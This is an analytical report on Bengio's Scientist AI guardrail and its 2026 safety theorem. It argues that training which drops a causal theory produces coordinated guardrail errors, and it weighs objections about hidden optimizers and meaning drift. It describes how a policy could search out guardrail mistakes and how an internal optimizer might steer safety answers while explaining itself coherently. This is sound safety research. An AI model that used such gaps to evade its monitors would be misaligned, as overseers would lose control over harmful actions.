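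Epistemic caution, the property that the Predictor is seldom confident when the posterior is not, follows almost immediately from the convergence assumption. At tolerance ρ, every failure is an error larger than ρ/2, so once δ_t falls below ρ/2, all failures are among the queries whose share shrinks to zero. The proof is correct, but the result depends entirely on the assumption. A unique minimum makes convergence plausible but doesn't guarantee it, and some diffusion samplers moved away from their targets with further training.

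In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) describes a cautious system as one that may fail to report something it could have deduced, but that people can trust when it confidently calls a statement true or false. Because future harm is uncertain, the system can seldom say confidently whether it will occur. Bengio proposes asking about the probability instead, for example whether the posterior probability of harm is below 0.01. That question has a definite answer once the prior and data are fixed.

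In the four-theory example, the answer is no, because the posterior probability of harm is 0.046. But working this out requires theory D, and a Predictor that never found D would confidently answer yes. Reformulating the question removes the uncertainty about the world but not the uncertainty caused by limited computation.

The paper acknowledges that caution is also a property of a distribution of queries, not of each query. If one query in a million depends on D, the Predictor can be confidently wrong about every such query and still have a failure rate of one in a million. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will approve can make these queries much more common. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio agrees that neural networks will always make mistakes and that a policy much smarter than its guardrail could find them. He proposes that the system estimate how reliable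 each of its answers is and reject the query when reliability is low. This works only if the estimate reflects the missing theory, which an estimate based on the sampler's own record can't do.

### Training that ignores consequences

The argument for unconverged Predictors first requires that nothing in training reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of its released predictions' effects on the world. This rules out reinforcement learning on real outcomes, as well as subtler feedback, such as saving several versions of the network and keeping the one whose predictions did best after release. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of its own predictions. In one possible design, the loss has one term for explaining past data and another for forecasting the future, and the program blocks gradients from the forecasts to the explanations.

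Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version, called consequence-invariance, based on symmetry. It uses shuffles of possible futures that leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if applying any such shuffle to the Predictor before an update has the same effect as applying it afterwards. These shuffles leave the exact posterior unchanged because they alter neither the prior nor the data.

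The paper's example is a marker that moves one step left or right at a time, with odds that depend on the released forecast. The shuffle swaps left and right. If an invariant Predictor's forecasts push the marker right at position 1, they must push it left equally hard at position −1. Steering the marker to position 3 from everywhere would require a push to the right at both positions, so no invariant Predictor can do it. An invariant Predictor could still steer the marker to 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 where it is. The protection therefore depends on how many relevant symmetries the world has, which the paper doesn't analyze.

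A real network will make lopsided errors that break the symmetry, so the paper requires symmetry only of the training process and the loss. Even this requirement is hard to test from outside. It also does not affect which theories training finds, so a process could satisfy it completely and never find D.

### Dangerous Predictors and the theorem

Designers first specify a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. The residual risk of a Predictor Q compares the guarded system in use with a system that withholds every prediction:

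a_H(Q) = log-odds of H with the guarded Predictor − log-odds of H with every prediction withheld

Negative values count as zero. Q is dangerous if a_H(Q) exceeds a limit, A_safe, which the designers also choose. Both probabilities of H come from the exact posterior, so the definition measures danger as an ideal reasoner with the same data would judge it.

Suppose the probability of harm is 0.001 if the system withholds everything and 0.046 if the guardrail allows the action in the four-theory example. The log-odds of harm then rise by 3.9, so with A_safe set to 1, a Predictor that approves the action because it lacks D counts as dangerous. The definition depends only on what happens, not on why the guardrail failed. Bengio and colleagues say their reasoning should apply whether the errors come from a hidden optimizer or from ordinary approximation error.

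The theorem compares Predictors that have similar losses. It divides the range of possible losses into narrow bands and uses two quantities:

- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band among randomly initialized networks, before training.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band.

The result is that, at every training step,

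probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

For the proof, split the probability at step t according to the band B that contains the Predictor's loss:

P_t(dangerous) = Σ P_t(dangerous | B) × P_t(B)

By the definition of C_bad, P_t(dangerous | B) is at most C_bad times the fraction before training, and that fraction is at most R_shell. So each term is at most C_bad × R_shell × P_t(B). Since the probabilities P_t(B) sum to one, the sum of the terms is at most C_bad × R_shell.

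Suppose there are only two bands, and one in a billion random networks is dangerous in the first and one in ten million in the second. R_shell is the larger of these fractions, 10⁻⁷. If training makes dangerous networks at most 100 times more common within each band, the bound is 100 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁵.

The paper formally requires only that C_bad be finite, which is a very weak condition. In the example, C_bad = 10⁹ is always large enough, because it would allow every network in both bands to be dangerous after training. The bound would then be 100, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed one. The theorem is useful only if the bound is far below one, and Bengio and colleagues argue informally that it is. They describe the theorem as algebraic once the condition on C_bad holds.

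Measuring R_shell is difficult too. It includes the fraction of dangerous networks among random ones with a very low loss, and random initialization practically never produces a network with such a low loss. The paper suggests adversarial searches within narrow bands and sampling methods from statistical physics. A search could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but finding none wouldn't establish the claim.

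### Why coordinated errors should be rare

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio illustrates this with Go in his 2025 talk. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes a hundred moves, a player who moves at random finds a winning sequence with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

The 2026 paper applies the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Let H be severe harm to many users who were healthy at the start. The chatbot would have to make each of them gradually more vulnerable over many turns, and the guardrail would have to misjudge those turns as safe. With 100 critical turns for each of 100 users, that makes 10,000 errors. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is

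0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

Bengio and colleagues call this a heuristic and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of Predictors that make the whole set of errors, however the errors are related.

A second appendix replaces the multiplication with a geometric argument. For each band B it gives

P_t(dangerous | B) ≤ exp[K_B(t) + K_B^μ + log N_H(B) − d_B × Ψ_B]

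| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K_B(t) | How far features that affect training, such as the size of the gradient, can single out dangerous Predictors |
| K_B^μ | How far random initialization favours dangerous Predictors compared with an even spread over the band |
| log N_H(B) | The number of different patterns of error that would produce H, on a log scale |
| d_B × Ψ_B | The number of independent ways a Predictor in the band can vary, times a rate that expresses how unusual a dangerous pattern is |

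The last term has to outweigh the other three. In the simplest case, a Predictor's deviation from the posterior points in a random direction in a space of d_B dimensions, of which m_H matter for H. On average, a share m_H / d_B of the squared deviation falls in those m_H dimensions. If d_B is a million and m_H is 10,000, the average share is 1 per cent, and the paper's formula puts the chance of a share at least twice that large below about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

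According to the appendix, the estimate can collapse if the errors that matter for H line up with flat directions of the loss. Along these directions, a Predictor can change a great deal while its loss barely changes.

### One missing theory, ten thousand errors

Mode dropping tests the argument in a way the paper does not discuss. The objection below is this report's own analysis, not a published criticism.

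In the chatbot example, suppose that a certain kind of reassurance slowly harms vulnerable people according to theory D but is harmless according to A, B and C. All 10,000 critical turns use this reassurance, so every harm estimate depends on D. A Predictor without D classifies all of them as safe. The errors have a common cause, so the chance that they all occur is roughly the chance that training drops D.

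Suppose that chance is 1 per cent. The table compares this case with independent errors.

| | Independent errors | One missing theory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given estimate is far too low | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of errors per Predictor | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of no errors | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 99% |
| Chance of all 10,000 errors | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1% |

The error rate for a single query is the same in both columns, so that rate alone can't support a figure like 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The calculation also depends on how the errors are related, and averaging over theories makes them strongly correlated.

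One per cent is an assumption, chosen to match the paper's figure. Some test problems were much worse. On the largest deceptive grid, the best exploration method left about three quarters of the target distribution in modes that training never reached. Underweighting D does not always cause the errors, though, since a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 still blocks the four-theory action if D has a fifth of its correct probability. The harm also needs a source of bad actions. A chatbot trained to please its users might be such a source, without intending harm, if users like the reassurance.

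The theorem applies to one harmful event fixed in advance. If 200 different harms each depended on a separate theory, and training had an independent 1 per cent chance of dropping each theory, the chance of missing at least one harm would be about 87 per cent.

### Where the missing theory enters the bound

All of this is consistent with the theorem. If a Predictor without D is dangerous and training produces one with probability 1 per cent, then C_bad × R_shell is at least 0.01, so at least one of the two factors must be larger than the informal arguments suggest.

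R_shell could be the larger one, because the number of queries may greatly overstate how many ways a Predictor can vary. The paper takes d_B to be roughly the number of possible queries, or fewer if the band is uneven. But a Predictor that answers by averaging over four theories has only three free numbers, since the four probabilities sum to one, and changing D's probability changes thousands of answers at once. However many queries there are, a deviation in a random direction in these three dimensions has a 15 per cent chance of lowering D's probability with at least half of its squared length along that dimension.

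With a million theories, a random deviation would rarely concentrate on D, so R_shell could be tiny. But training leaves out whole theories that its search doesn't reach, rather than moving in random directions, and C_bad has to account for the difference. If R_shell were 10⁻⁸⁵⁰, C_bad would have to be at least 10⁸⁴⁸.

Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because training has no signal that identifies dangerous Predictors. They argue that training would need accidental information about where these Predictors are to concentrate on them. The size of the gradient can supply that information. Compare two samplers with a reverse KL of 0.05. The first draws D once in a million times and is otherwise correct. The second draws A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.75, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.03. With exact reverse-KL gradients and a learning rate of 1, a single step cuts the second sampler's loss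 from 0.050 to 0.028, while the first sampler needs more than 70,000 steps to recover half of D's probability.

Training therefore moves the healthy sampler out of the loss band and leaves the dangerous one in it. After a few steps, dangerous samplers make up a much larger share of the band than at the start, although nothing in the loss refers to harm. The paper's term K_B(t) covers this case, since the paper lists gradient size among the features that could single out dangerous Predictors. The sampler without D also lies along a flat direction of the kind the appendix warns about. The paper doesn't specify a loss, so the strength of the effect in a Scientist AI is unknown. Forward KL would bring D back much faster, but only if training had posterior draws that included D.

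Cautious initialization offers limited help here. According to the paper, a network whose initial answers are near 0.5 is unlikely to underestimate harm at the start. Training then has to lower the estimates for the many harmless actions. A network without D has no basis for treating the dangerous action differently, so its estimate for that action falls too.

### What the paper offers in reply

Omitting a theory doesn't give the Predictor an aim, so in this respect the paper's main claim survives. Bengio defines agency as causing outcomes robustly, despite randomness and opposition, and a Predictor that lacks D doesn't do this. If someone describes D to it, the error may disappear, whereas a system with a hidden aim would look for another way to mislead. Missing theories also sometimes make a guardrail too strict, when an action is safe according to the omitted theory. But the theorem counts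 Predictors by the harm they allow, so these points support the claim that the Predictor has no hidden aims but don't change the bound on danger.

The paper also requires training to give a minimum share of its weight to safety queries, including every query whose answer could change the probability of H. The errors of a Predictor without D would then increase the training loss, but the increase may be small. Suppose a tenth of training queries concern safety and one in a thousand of those depends on D. Answering 0.001 instead of 0.046 adds about 0.13 nats of forward KL on each such query, or 0.000013 averaged over all of training. Answering 0.51 instead of 0.50 on all the other queries would add 0.0002, about fifteen times as much. Developers could raise the weight of queries that depend on D if they knew which ones they were.

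Another difficulty with this reply is that the paper's loss measures disagreement with the posterior, which nobody can compute on these queries. The program therefore has to estimate the loss from data and from the latent statements that the Explainer proposes. If the data contain no similar harm and the Explainer never proposes D, the estimated loss on a safety query can be zero even when the predictor's answer is wrong.

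The safety argument also has support from the paper's rule that the Explainer must propose "X is true" whenever a record contains someone's claim that X. If a psychologist has published theory D, training on that article forces the Predictor to give D a probability, which then receives gradients. This protects against forgetting theories that people have written down, but it doesn't cover a theory nobody has proposed. The rule also doesn't require the Explainer to propose D when the guardrail evaluates a chatbot's message, because that query might not mention the article.

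The remaining reply, in an appendix on intractable posteriors, is that the accuracy guarantees are asymptotic in data and computation. The appendix relies on averaging over the Explainer's proposals, on safety margins and on abstention. None of these helps if no proposal contains D and the error estimate doesn't reflect its absence. The paper's main text adds that approximation errors will appear as elevated loss or uncertainty. This is often false for dropped modes, because a sampler can give D almost no probability and still have a low loss and perfect diagnostics.

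Bengio and colleagues leave corrections for finite computation to future work and exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and lists one-off honest mistakes among the things it does not cover. Errors from a missing theory fit this exclusion only partly, because they are honest and come from limited computation but are also coordinated. According to the sparsity argument, such coordination is nearly impossible without an aim.

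### Hidden optimizers and other objections

An older worry is that training a predictor might produce a network that pursues goals internally. The LessWrong forum post *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of heuristics. A commenter objects that developers fit predictors to past observations and then extrapolate, so predictors don't work like agents trying to make their forecasts come true.

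The 2026 paper responds in several ways to the worry that a predictor could contain a hidden optimizer before it converges. At the exact optimum, the posterior rules out a hidden optimizer. Before training reaches that point, an optimizer would have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which is rare at every level of loss according to the sparsity argument. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes long plans harder. When the system reasons through the Explainer, it has to state the claims behind its answer, and the loss penalizes inconsistent probabilities for those claims. Fornasiere and colleagues expect this to make hidden goals harder to conceal and easier to discover.

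The common-cause objection also applies here, though with less force. Multiplying 10,000 chances of 1 per cent assumes the errors are independent, but an internal optimizer would be a single mechanism that produced them all. Its probability depends on how easily it arises, not on the number of errors. The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ corresponds to about 66,000 bits. If initialization favoured simple mechanisms, as the Scientist AI prior favours short theories, any harmful mechanism that took fewer bits to describe would have a higher probability than that. It could still be very improbable, since a mechanism that took an extra 200 bits would have a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. A dropped theory is a more likely failure because it needs no added mechanism.

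Bengio and colleagues concede that they have not fully solved eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a network to output what it internally represents as true. Knowledge that the network can't express in words could stay hidden from the Explainer. Their remaining concern is that an optimizer in the network's weights could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

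The meaning of a statement could also shift during training. When asked which part of his programme might be hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that latent variables would drift from their ordinary meanings. For example, if "harm" came to mean "harm that someone reported", every estimate of unreported harm would be too low. The 2026 paper accepts that such a systematic shift would be dangerous. It again relies on the sparsity argument, and also on consistency across paraphrases, contradictions and measurements, which the drifted meaning would tend to violate. This defence is better than the one against a missing theory, because people can write tests for the meaning of a word they already use.

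*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another LessWrong post, predates the theorem and criticizes Scientist AI as a whole. One of its two main objections is that a system without goals can still give dangerous advice. Asked how to cure cancer, it might describe steps that include building an agent. The guardrail is supposed to withhold such answers, and the 2026 paper claims to address only misalignment that arises within the Predictor.

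The post's other objection is that nobody can learn causal models from observations without acting on the world or making causal assumptions. A commenter replies that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects. The 2026 paper builds in that ordering and assumes that the data eventually reveal as much about the causal structure as observable facts can. When several causal theories fit the data, the exact posterior keeps them all, and the guardrail can take each into account. A trained Predictor that kept only one would have dropped a mode. Passive data thus leave more rival theories for training to find.

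More recently, Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, present the Predictor as one safeguard among several, alongside conventional software controls, independent verifiers, monitoring and human review. They describe these controls as partially independent. How independent they are matters a great deal when a theory is missing because, as with ensembles, a second verifier that learned from the same data and took its hypotheses from the same source could miss D whenever the Predictor does.
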